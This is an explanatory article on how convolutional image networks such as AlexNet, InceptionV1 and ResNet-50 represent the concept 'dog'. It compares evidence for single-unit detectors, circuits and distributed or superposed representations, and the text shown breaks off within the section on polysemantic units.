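# How convolutional networks represent a concept such as "dog"

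## From pixels to a label: the parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network processes an image through a series of layers, each of which measures how strongly certain small patterns occur in the output of the layer before. Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced the design in 1989, and its early uses included reading handwritten digits. Since 2012 it has been a standard tool for labelling photographs. The network takes in the brightness values of the pixels and outputs a score for each category its designers chose. The weights that define the patterns start out random. A training procedure gives the network labelled photographs, compares its scores with the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through the photographs, the network labels new pictures well, so some of the numbers it computes between the pixels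 and the scores must depend on whether a dog is present.

### Convolution and units

The basic operation of a layer is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. Grosse, in *CSC2515 Lecture 6*, a set of course slides from the University of Toronto, includes this filter among his examples:

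```
1   0  -1
2   0  -2
1   0  -1
```

Take a patch of nine grey pixels with brightness 10 in the left and middle columns and 0 in the right column. The left column adds 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, the other two add nothing, and the result is 40. On a patch with brightness 10 throughout, the left column adds 40, the right column subtracts 40, and the result is 0. If the bright side is on the right, the result is −40. So this filter measures one thing, a vertical edge with the light on its left. (Textbook convolution flips the filter before multiplying. Because a network learns its weights anyway, most software skips the flip.)

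The network slides the filter over the whole image and computes a result at each position. These results form a grid called an activation map, with high values where the pattern occurs. A learned detector that is the same at every position may be called a channel, filter, neuron or unit. In the first layer, a unit's weights cover the three colour planes of the image. In deeper layers, they cover all the maps of the layer below, so a 3×3 filter over 64 maps has 576 weights and can respond to an arrangement of edges, while a first-layer filter responds only to an edge.

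Using the same weights everywhere greatly reduces the number of weights needed. In an example from Grosse's slides, an image of 200×200 pixels needs 4 million weights if 40,000 detectors each have a fixed position and their own 10×10 weights, but only 10,000 if 100 filters of the same size slide over the image. Sharing weights also lets the same filter detect an ear in the top left corner or at the bottom right.

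### ReLU, pooling and the receptive field

The convolution's output then passes through the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(x) = max(x, 0). The 40 above stays 40 and the −40 becomes 0. Without a nonlinear function like this between layers, a single convolution could replace the whole stack, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

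Many networks also pool their activation maps. Max pooling replaces each small neighbourhood of a map with its largest value, and average pooling replaces it with the mean. Pooling shrinks the map and discards the exact position of a pattern within each neighbourhood. A convolution can also shrink the map if its filter moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2).

As the maps shrink, each value in them depends on a larger piece of the photograph. Fleuret, in *Deep learning 1.3. What is really happening?*, calls this piece the unit's receptive field. Two successive 3×3 filters cover the same receptive field as one 5×5 filter, as *Vehicle Detection in Deep Learning* (2019) illustrates. Strides make the receptive field grow faster. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, a value after the first convolution depends on a square 7 pixels wide. The square is 11 pixels wide after the max pooling that follows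 and 19 after the next 3×3 convolution.

As receptive fields grow from layer to layer, the units respond to different kinds of structure. Zeiler and Fergus gave the classic demonstration in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. For a random selection of units, they collected the nine strongest activations over a set of validation photographs, then ran the network's operations backwards from each activation to the pixels to find the structure that had caused it. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Third-layer units responded to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer units to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer units to whole objects in varying poses, including dogs. The nine image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but tracing the activations back to the pixels showed that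 the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

Grosse points out to his students that this method is limited, because a unit may detect only red even if the images that activate it most strongly all show stop signs. The top nine images also don't show how the unit responds to the thousands of pictures that activate it moderately. But people who disagree about nearly everything else on this topic accept the general order, from edges through textures to object parts.

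### Four networks

Most of the research on this subject uses a handful of networks, all of them made for the same yearly contest in labelling photographs.

- AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, in which every value feeds every other. According to Zeiler and Fergus it had an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.1 percent for the runner-up.
- VGG-16 (2014) has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, as *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) describes it, and relies on small 3×3 filters throughout.
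- InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet (2014), has 22 layers and runs filters of several sizes side by side within a layer.
- ResNet-50 (2015) adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that without shortcuts, a network of 34 layers made more errors than one of 18, even on the training images. With shortcuts, a group of layers has to learn only the difference F(x) between its input x and the desired output F(x) + x, and the 34-layer network made fewer errors than the 18-layer one, 25.0 percent against 27.9.

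Transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer, have since become the usual choice for large vision systems. Convolutional networks are close behind at plain labelling, and *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.5 percent correct for them against 86.0 percent for transformers. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) reports that convolutional networks are still a widely used baseline in factory inspection.

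### How many numbers one photograph becomes

The layer sizes that He and colleagues give for ResNet-50 allow a simple count. Multiply the number of positions in a map by the number of units, stage by stage:

| Point in ResNet-50 | Height × width × units | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels (three colours) | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| After the first convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
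| After max pooling | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
| End of the second stage | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| End of the third stage | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| End of the fourth stage | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| End of the last convolutional block | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| After averaging over positions | 1 × 1 × 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Class scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |

ResNet-50's first layer turns each photograph into more than five times as many numbers as it had pixel values. Even the last convolutional block puts out two thirds as many values as the input. The steep drop comes at the very end, when the network averages each of the 2,048 maps over its 49 positions. AlexNet has a similar profile. In the figures that Grosse reproduces from the original paper, the count rises from 150,528 inputs to 253,440 values in the first layer, then falls to 43,264 in the fifth and to 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000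 in the last three.

The number of values in a layer does not measure how much information it holds. The first convolution outputs 802,816 numbers, but they are all computed from the pixels, so they cannot contain anything about the scene that the pixels lacked. Similarly, 2,048 numbers with many decimal places could in principle encode a lot of detail, or very little if most of them are near zero or rise and fall together. Whether the later layers compress the image in any stricter sense depends on how one measures compression.

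### The activation vector and the read-out

The 2,048 averages are the most studied numbers in the network. Together they form an activation vector, a list of the responses of all the units in one layer. The responses can be taken at a single position or, as here, averaged over the image. Researchers often freeze the network, remove everything after this point, and use the vector as a general description of the photograph. *Open Horizons* (2025), a comparison of image encoders, still uses ResNet-50 this way as its convolutional baseline.

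Write the vector as h = (h₁, h₂, …, h₂₀₄₈). A direction is a list of weights v of the same length, and the response along that direction is the weighted sum

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈.

With three units, if a photograph gives h = (3, 0, 2) and the direction is v = (0.5, −1, 1), the response is 1.5 + 0 + 2 = 3.5. A single unit is the special case of a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. "The network has a dog unit" is therefore a stronger claim than "the network has a dog direction", because a direction can also combine several units.

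The last layer of ResNet-50, the linear read-out, has a direction for each class k, given by a vector wₖ of 2,048 weights. It uses these weights and a constant bₖ to compute the class score sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ. A final step called softmax turns the thousand scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Because h is an average over 49 positions and the read-out is a weighted sum, a class score is also the average of 49 local scores, one for each cell of the 7×7 grid, plus the constant. A dog that fills a corner of the picture can therefore raise the score for its breed through a few cells. The architecture does not determine how many units matter for a class. The weights for "golden retriever" might be almost entirely on one unit or spread over several hundred, which can only be determined by inspecting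 the trained network.

### A thousand classes and no "dog"

The classes come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs arranged by the nouns of WordNet, an English lexical database in which every noun sits under a more general one. The labelling contest uses a subset with 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training photographs and one correct label for each photograph, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in WordNet, which means that "dog" cannot be a class if "whippet" is one.

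Dogs nonetheless take up a large share of the list, because in 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to make the contest test finer distinctions. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds. The *IMAGENET 1000 Class List* that comes with WekaDeeplearning4j, a machine-learning software package, has 118, from Chihuahua at number 151 to Mexican hairless at 268. The higher figure may include some of the wild dogs that follow a few places later (dingo, dhole and African hunting dog). Domestic cats have five classes. The imbalance comes from WordNet, where the branch under "dog" is 25 times the size of the branch under "cat", according to *BREEDS* (2020).

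A network that trains on this list receives at least 86,000 photographs of dogs (118 classes with no fewer than 732 pictures each), none of which has the label "dog". The organisers also typed "whippet dog" into the search engines to find pictures of whippets, but the network never received the word "dog". It did not receive the class hierarchy either. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) notes that the classifiers it examined made no use of the hierarchy in training. The usual training error depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the picture shows a Siberian husky and the network gives that class a probability of 0.4, the error is the same whether the other 0.6 went to "malamute" or to "airliner".

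Anyone can add up the probabilities of the 118 breeds and call the sum "dog", but the concept then comes from the person doing the adding. Any general dog signal inside the network is a by-product of learning the breeds. There is good reason to expect one, because a filter that responds to a wet black nose is useful for a hundred classes at once, and the network must also distinguish every breed from the timber wolf and the coyote, which have their own classes. But the signal may also reflect things that appear alongside dogs. Russakovsky and colleagues found that a labelled object fills 35.8 percent of the picture on average, so much of what the network receives with the label "beagle" is background or other objects.

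Researchers have described the signal for "dog" in three ways. The first view is that training turns single units into detectors, so a unit in the later layers responds to dogs, or at least to dog heads, and its response is the concept. The second is that the concept is a direction spread over many units, none of which has to represent dogs by itself. On this view, a layer may even hold more such directions than it has units, which is called superposition. The third is that the later layers respond to whatever accompanies dogs in the training photographs, such as fur texture or a lawn, and the network can give the right label without having anything a person would recognise as the concept of a dog.

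## The view that single units become detectors of objects

The first evidence that single units become detectors of dogs, or of dog heads, came from pictures of what activates a unit. The case became much stronger when researchers scored units against labelled images and examined the weights connecting the units.

### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus made the pictures, which range from corners in the second layer to whole dogs in the fifth, by running a network backwards. They choose one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and reverse the layer's operations one at a time. Max pooling has no exact inverse, so they record where each largest value came from on the way up and return values to those positions on the way down. They then apply ReLU again and convolve the result with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. Repeating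 this for every layer below produces an image that resembles a small piece of the original photograph, in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

The recorded positions come from one photograph, so each picture explains only one response to that photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method does not always work well in networks without max pooling, and that it produced no sharp, recognisable structure in the higher layers of one such network.

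Zeiler and Fergus tested their traced pictures by covering parts of the photographs. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian and, at each position, recorded the total activity of the fifth-layer unit that had responded most strongly and the probability of the correct breed. The traced picture for that unit showed the dog's face. When the square covered the face, both the unit's activity and the probability of "pomeranian" fell, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", because the photograph also contained a ball. Another of their photographs shows that the most active unit may not explain the network's answer. Its strongest fifth-layer unit responded to faces, but the class score depended on the dog, so other units must have represented the dog.

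Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network represents a dog's eye as the same part in different dogs. In five frontal photographs, they masked the left eye, the right eye, the nose or random patches, and measured how consistently each kind of masking changed the activation vector across the dogs. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, the eyes scored 0.067 and 0.069 and the nose 0.079, against 0.107 for random patches. By the seventh layer, the gap had nearly closed (0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073), which they suggest may be because the upper layers separate breeds. Five photographs is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the fifth layer having a stable representation of a dog's eye.

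### Object detectors without object labels

We would expect a network trained on 118 dog breeds to develop dog units, because its labels are nearly dog labels already. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used labels that named places rather than objects. They trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms, art galleries and amusement parks.

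To find out what a unit responded to, the researchers first measured which part of an image affected its response. They covered 11×11-pixel squares at about 5,000 positions in each of the unit's top images and recorded how much the response changed. In the last pooling layer, the region that mattered was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the architecture allows 195. The researchers then cropped the images to these regions and showed the top 60 for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The workers described in their own words what the images had in common, marked the images that did not fit, and said whether the description named a colour, texture, surface, part, object or scene.

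Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people at different sizes or doing different things, and six to lamps, each of a different type. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how often the object is the most useful one for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it occurs in scenes (0.54). Beds, for example, distinguish bedrooms from other places. When Zhou and colleagues removed everything from bedroom photographs that the network did not need to recognize the scene, the bed remained in 87 percent of them.

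Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on a network of the same design trained on ImageNet. In this network, 15 of the 256 units responded to dogs, and several more responded to dogs' bodies and legs. "Dog" was not one of this network's labels either, so these units are about as direct as the evidence for this view gets. But the network had 15 such units rather than a single dog detector, and the workers judged each unit only by the images that activated it most. Zhou and colleagues also could not rule out that the other 115 units in the scene network carried a complementary code made of textures or parts.

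### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

Human descriptions are slow to collect and hard to compare between networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a score. They merged several image collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and so obtained masks for 1,197 concepts. Then, for each unit:

1. They ran every image through the network and collected the unit's activation maps.
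2. They found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images.
3. They enlarged each map to the size of the image and highlighted the region above that level.
4. They compared the highlighted regions with the masks for every concept, and gave the unit the name of the concept that matched best.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the highlighted region matches the mask. It is the number of pixels in both, divided by the number in at least one, with each counted across the whole collection. Suppose a unit highlights 200 pixels, the dog masks cover 500, and 140 pixels are in both. The union is 200 + 500 − 140 = 560, and the IoU is 140/560 = 0.25. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04.

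That pass mark looks very low, but the highest possible score can also be low. If a concept covers 5 percent of all positions, a unit that highlights 0.5 percent of positions can score at most 0.5/5 = 0.10, even when every highlighted position lies inside the concept. At the pass mark of 0.04, about 42 percent of the unit's highlighted area lies on the concept, compared with 5 percent by chance. So a "detector" in this sense is strongly selective for its concept, but more than half of its strongest responses may fall on something else. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

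An extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), compares the automatic names for units in AlexNet with human descriptions of them. The counts below are for the network trained on scenes and use the human descriptions where a second group of raters accepted them.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Accepted description | Colours | Textures | Object parts | Objects |
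|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

Object units make up 2 percent of the first layer and 45 percent of the fifth. The raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic names in the fifth layer, compared with 91 percent of the human descriptions, so the score is a usable but noisy substitute for human judgement.

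Deeper networks gave more matches. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to label 365 kinds of scene, this time using masks from a segmentation program and a threshold of 1 percent. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 object classes and 25 kinds of part, so matches to parts peaked in an earlier layer than matches to whole objects. Unit 150 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the network had been trained only on scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar". On ImageNet photographs, which were not used in training, a simple threshold on this unit separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also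 switched units off to test whether the scene labels depend on them.

Units that match concepts would be weak evidence for this view if random combinations of units matched concepts equally well. Szegedy and colleagues had reported that such combinations seemed as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this claim in 2017 on the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer. They replaced the units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, which amounts to rotating the activation vector. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer could reverse it. In the extended version of the study, a network whose upper layers were retrained on rotated activations reached 51.7 percent accuracy, against 51.9 percent without the rotation. Yet the number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 percent. Training therefore favours single units over random directions.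 The experiment did not compare units with directions chosen to fit a concept, which a defender of distributed concepts would propose.

Two findings limit how far the result applies to "dog". Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, noticeably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. A network can evidently label pictures just as well with fewer units that match a human word.

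### Making the image that excites a unit most

Feature visualisation avoids the ambiguity of top-scoring photographs by making an image from scratch. According to Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, the idea goes back to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed looking for the input x that gives a unit its largest response, subject to a limit on the size of x. The search begins with random noise. At each step the computer calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the unit's activation, then adjusts all the pixels to increase it. The network's weights stay fixed.

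In this plain form, the method produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (2017) sorts the remedies by how strongly they constrain the image. One remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A third restricts the search to images that a second model scores as realistic. Stronger constraints make the picture look more natural, but they also make it harder to tell whether a detail came from the unit or from the constraint.

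A single generated image may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. Generating several images at once, and favouring differences between them, can reveal more. *Feature Visualization* describes unit 143 in a middle layer of InceptionV1, for which the ordinary procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the procedure had to produce varied images, some had no eyes, but all had fur. Photographs confirmed that the unit responded mostly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon of a similar colour and texture. The first image alone would have suggested that the unit detected dog heads rather than fur. The same technique reveals polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

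### Seven arguments about a curve

How much evidence would establish that a unit really detects what it seems to detect? Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay from OpenAI, chose a modest case to answer this. In an early layer of InceptionV1 they found a family of units that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Their argument that these units detect curves has seven parts:

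1. Feature visualisation reliably produces curves, and since the procedure adds to the image only what raises the activation, the curve is a cause of the response.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite a unit strongly contain curves at its orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flawed curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
3. Drawn curves of many orientations and degrees of curvature excite the units as expected, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
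4. When one rotates a photograph that excites a unit, its response fades and that of the unit with the next orientation grows. Together the family covers the full circle.
5. The weights leading into a unit form a recognisable method for finding curves.
6. The later units that use its output are ones that would need curves, such as detectors of circles and spirals.
7. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, from their own understanding of how it works, and the result behaved much like the learned one.

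The fifth argument is the most unusual because it does not depend on any choice of images. A curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, and the weights from each of these form a 5×5 grid. Between units that prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid lie along a curve. At each point along it, the unit's activation rises if the layer below detects a short piece of curve running in the right direction, and falls if the piece runs the opposite way. The weights rotate with the unit's preferred orientation, so the same layout recurs at every angle in the family.

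Olah and colleagues concede that the seven arguments do not rule out a curve detector also responding to some rare second stimulus. But the arguments have different weaknesses, and a unit that only happened to correlate with curves would have to pass all seven to be mistaken for a curve detector. A dog unit has to meet the same standard, and some of the tests take far more work because a dog's head is harder to draw at every angle than an arc. Olah and colleagues note that a three-dimensional model of a dog could supply the images.

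### The dog-head circuit

Olah and colleagues describe a unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. The unit's visualisation shows an impossible arrangement of dog features, and the photographs that activate it show dogs' heads. This unit is the best single piece of evidence for the detector view because the researchers also traced how the network builds it.

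A circuit is a group of connected units together with the weights between them. The circuit for dog heads spans four layers. Through three of them, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway combines simpler structures, such as snouts and fur, into larger ones. At every stage, negative weights connect the two pathways, so evidence for a left-facing head lowers the response of the right-facing units, and vice versa. In the last step, units with positive weights from both pathways respond to a head in either pose.

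A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the inhibition does. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one. The left unit computes relu(l − r), the right unit computes relu(r − l), and the final unit adds the two. A clear left-facing head with l = 3 and r = 0 gives 3 + 0 = 3, and a clear right-facing head gives 0 + 3 = 3. If a picture mixes pieces of both poses, so that l = 3 and r = 3, the result is 0. A unit that computed l + r instead would give 3, 3 and 6, so it would respond most to the mixed picture. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

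The weights of InceptionV1 show that it detects dog heads partly by how their parts are arranged. A network that only checked whether eyes, fur and a snout occur near each other, in any order, would have been easier to learn and would suffice for many photographs. Because each connection is a small grid of weights, one can read off where in the receptive field a unit's input must appear. Some units in the circuit respond to a head together with a neck, and their positive weights from the head detectors lie only on the side where the head belongs for that pose. In the final step, the excitatory regions for the two poses extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts of both end up at the same point.

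Olah and colleagues add that some connections carry parts of a head directly to the later units, bypassing the left and right pathways. The later units may therefore still respond somewhat to loose parts, and the sketch with l and r exaggerates how completely the two sides cancel. Olah and colleagues had read the circuit from the weights but left testing it by editing the weights for later. A dog-head unit is also narrower than a unit for "dog", because the network may correctly label the breed of a dog photographed from behind while the dog-head unit stays near zero.

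### When the picture misleads

Much of this work relies on feature visualisation, which Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed can be badly misleading in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built a network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. They combined a feather unit and a donut unit from InceptionV1 with a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. This is easy to do because a visualisation starts as noise and never looks like a photograph. When the input is a photograph, the classifier pushes the donut signal below zero, where ReLU removes it, so that only the feather signal gets through; when the input is synthetic, the feather signal is removed instead. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

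Geirhos and colleagues' second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that visualisations drive units to much higher activations than photographs do. They gave a layer of ResNet-50 extra filters that stay at zero for natural images and become active only at these higher activations. The visualisations of all 512 units in the layer then looked almost the same, while the network's accuracy did not change.

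Both demonstrations require someone to tamper with the network, but the more serious finding concerns ordinary networks. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units as those photographs do on the way through the network. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations layer by layer, using the similarity between two photographs of the same class as the upper limit, and found that the network processes visualisations largely along different paths from photographs. They also proved that no one can guarantee that a visualisation is reliable when little else is known about the network.

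This weakens the first of the seven arguments about curves. The synthetic image shows something that makes the unit respond, but perhaps not what makes it respond to photographs. But the detector view also rests on other arguments. Geirhos and colleagues define a method as unreliable if one can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. Dataset examples record that behaviour, so someone who ran photographs through their doctored unit would find that it responds to feathers, see a donut in the visualisation, and know that something was wrong. The same kind of comparison revealed the fur detector. The tampering would also be visible in the weights, as extra units and connections with no other purpose.

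The reply works better for curves than for dogs. To read a weight as "snout excites head", you must already know that the lower unit detects snouts, and part of that knowledge comes from visualisations. A curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, so every link can be checked. The dog-head circuit begins in the middle of the network, and its inputs also need explaining. Dataset examples can mislead too, as they did for the unit that turned out to respond to grass. The dog-head interpretation is supported by the agreement between photographs, synthetic images and weights, and by the spatial structure of the feature they agree on, which fur or a lawn would not have.

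### Circuits that a program finds

Olah and colleagues estimated that their essay took thousands of hours of studying individual units. Later work has tried to automate the search for circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the standard procedure, Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flows of information between them. Working from the output back towards the input, ACDC takes one edge at a time and replaces its activation with a corrupted one, for instance from an altered input. If the network's output probabilities hardly change, ACDC deletes the edge as unnecessary. The remaining edges form the circuit.

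ACDC was first used on language models. *EXP-CAM* (2025) credits Rajaram and colleagues with extending the approach to vision in 2024. They extracted the parts of vision networks responsible for recognising particular concepts and showed that targeted edits to those parts changed the predictions. The published account of the dog heads still lacks such an intervention. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies the approach to vision transformers. For each class, it pairs an ordinary image with a corrupted version that lacks the evidence for the object but that the network still processes as a natural image, and it keeps the connections that suffice for the model's decision. It then uses these circuits to steer the model's behaviour as a further check.

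A circuit that a program finds on one set of images may not match the full network on slightly different ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses this with software that mathematically proves properties of a network. Its algorithms can certify that a circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous region of inputs, that it still agrees when activations outside the circuit vary within a range, and that it has no unnecessary parts. On several vision models, these circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than circuits found by the usual methods.

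*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) traces a circuit in a six-layer convolutional network that compresses and reconstructs small photographs, but only at the level of whole layers, so the role of any single unit remains open. Finer searches can identify the connections on which a label depends, but they do not by themselves show that a unit along the path represents one nameable thing. *EXP-CAM* cites work by Nainani and colleagues (2024), which found that networks often reuse the same components for different inputs and change only how they connect them.

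## The view that a concept is a direction across many units

The counting argument for the second view is that a network that represents more concepts than a layer has units must represent some of them as combinations of units. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, so it could represent at most 256 concepts if each needed its own unit. Zhou and colleagues found 15 dog units in a layer of this size, which would leave fewer units for other concepts. Bau and colleagues searched AlexNet's fifth layer for 1,197 concepts, and these were only the ones for which people had already outlined examples by hand.

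Combinations of units can represent many more concepts than single units can. Ten units that are each on or off can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, but only ten if exactly one unit is on at a time. However, combinations can be ambiguous. If "dog" turns on units 1 and 2 and "car" turns on units 3 and 4, a picture with both produces the same pattern as a picture of anything else that turns on all four.

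The counting argument does not prove that networks share units among concepts. A network has to learn only the features that lower its training error, and there may be far fewer of those than there are things people have nouns for. The case for directions therefore depends on evidence from trained networks and on showing that shared units can work.

### The case for distributed representation

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) explain in *Distributed Representations* why a network might do better without a separate unit for each thing. (Hinton first issued the chapter as a technical report in 1984.) They call the scheme with one unit per thing local. In a distributed scheme, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things.

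One argument for this view concerns accuracy. Suppose a group of units records where a dot lies on a plane. Each unit is on when the dot is inside its circular zone, and the zones overlap. As the dot moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes every time it crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones mean more crossings, so the group records the position more precisely even though each unit is less precise. For a feature with k adjustable properties, n units and zones of radius r, the accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. If the zones do not overlap and each position has its own unit, the accuracy grows only with the kth root of n. An edge in three-dimensional space has six such properties, so doubling the radius of the overlapping zones makes its code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

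The scheme breaks down when many dots are present at once, because each zone then contains several of them. Hinton and colleagues put numbers on a similar limit with a network that maps written words to meanings. Each intermediate unit is on for any of w different words, each word turns on u of these units, and the network accepts a piece of meaning only if all u active units support it. If a proportion p of all words have that piece in their meaning, the probability of accepting it wrongly is

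f = (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ.

With w = 20 and u = 10, this is about 1 in 40 million when p = 0.01 and 0.23 when p = 0.1. Each unit can therefore respond to many different things, as long as those things are rare.

Distributed patterns also generalise without a separate mechanism. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With one unit per animal, training changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections. If chimpanzees and gorillas have overlapping patterns, the same training makes the network predict that gorillas like onions too. Hinton and colleagues propose that each ape's pattern has a part shared by all apes and a part specific to its species. If gibbons and orangutans also like onions, the changes to the shared part's connections reinforce one another. If they do not, training shifts the link with onions to the part specific to chimpanzees.

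Under this scheme, the network's concept of a dog would be whatever its patterns for ImageNet's 118 dog breeds have in common, even though none of the labels is "dog". Different parts of one pattern can define different types, so the pattern for a beagle could mark it as both a "dog" and a "pet".

Removing one unit from a distributed network should also make several concepts slightly less reliable. If a single unit carried "dog", removing it should instead leave the network unable to recognise dogs but able to recognise nearly everything else. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network with 20 intermediate units on 20 words, and it produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable and did not eliminate any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them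 it produced the exact meaning of another word.

### Random directions look meaningful too

These arguments show that a distributed code can work, but the networks in them were tiny and the tasks artificial. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined networks that label images, including AlexNet and a network for handwritten digits. They collected the images that gave a single unit its largest response, then drew a random direction v and collected the images whose activations h gave the largest v · h. The second group seemed to have as much in common as the first, and the researchers concluded that there was no distinction between single units in the upper layers and random combinations of them.

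They judged the images by eye, which is a weak test. Similar photographs have similar activation vectors, so the images that score highest along almost any direction will resemble one another. This weakens the early evidence for single units just as much, because much of it also consisted of a few top images that seemed to belong together. The rotation test by Bau and colleagues, which used labelled pixels instead of judgement by eye, favoured single units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites that result and measures how much each unit contributes to accuracy.

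To represent "dog" as a combination of units, a layer needs only one direction with the right weights, and a random direction will almost never have them. A fair test of this view therefore fits a direction to the concept, rather than choosing one at random, and compares it with the best single unit, as a method called Net2Vec later did.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why training should favour units over random directions. In a purely linear network, the next layer's weights could undo any rotation, so the directions of individual units would not be special. ReLU makes them special because it acts on each unit separately. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged. Features therefore tend to line up with units, but they cannot all do so if there are more features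 than units. Elhage and colleagues think that both effects occur, in which case a layer should contain some units that represent a single feature and others that represent several.

### Cars among the dog detectors

InceptionV1 contains some units that respond to one thing, such as its curve detectors and its dog-head unit, and others that respond to several. Unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these things might share some subtle shape, but feature visualisation showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing to connect the cats to the cars. Units like this make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections.

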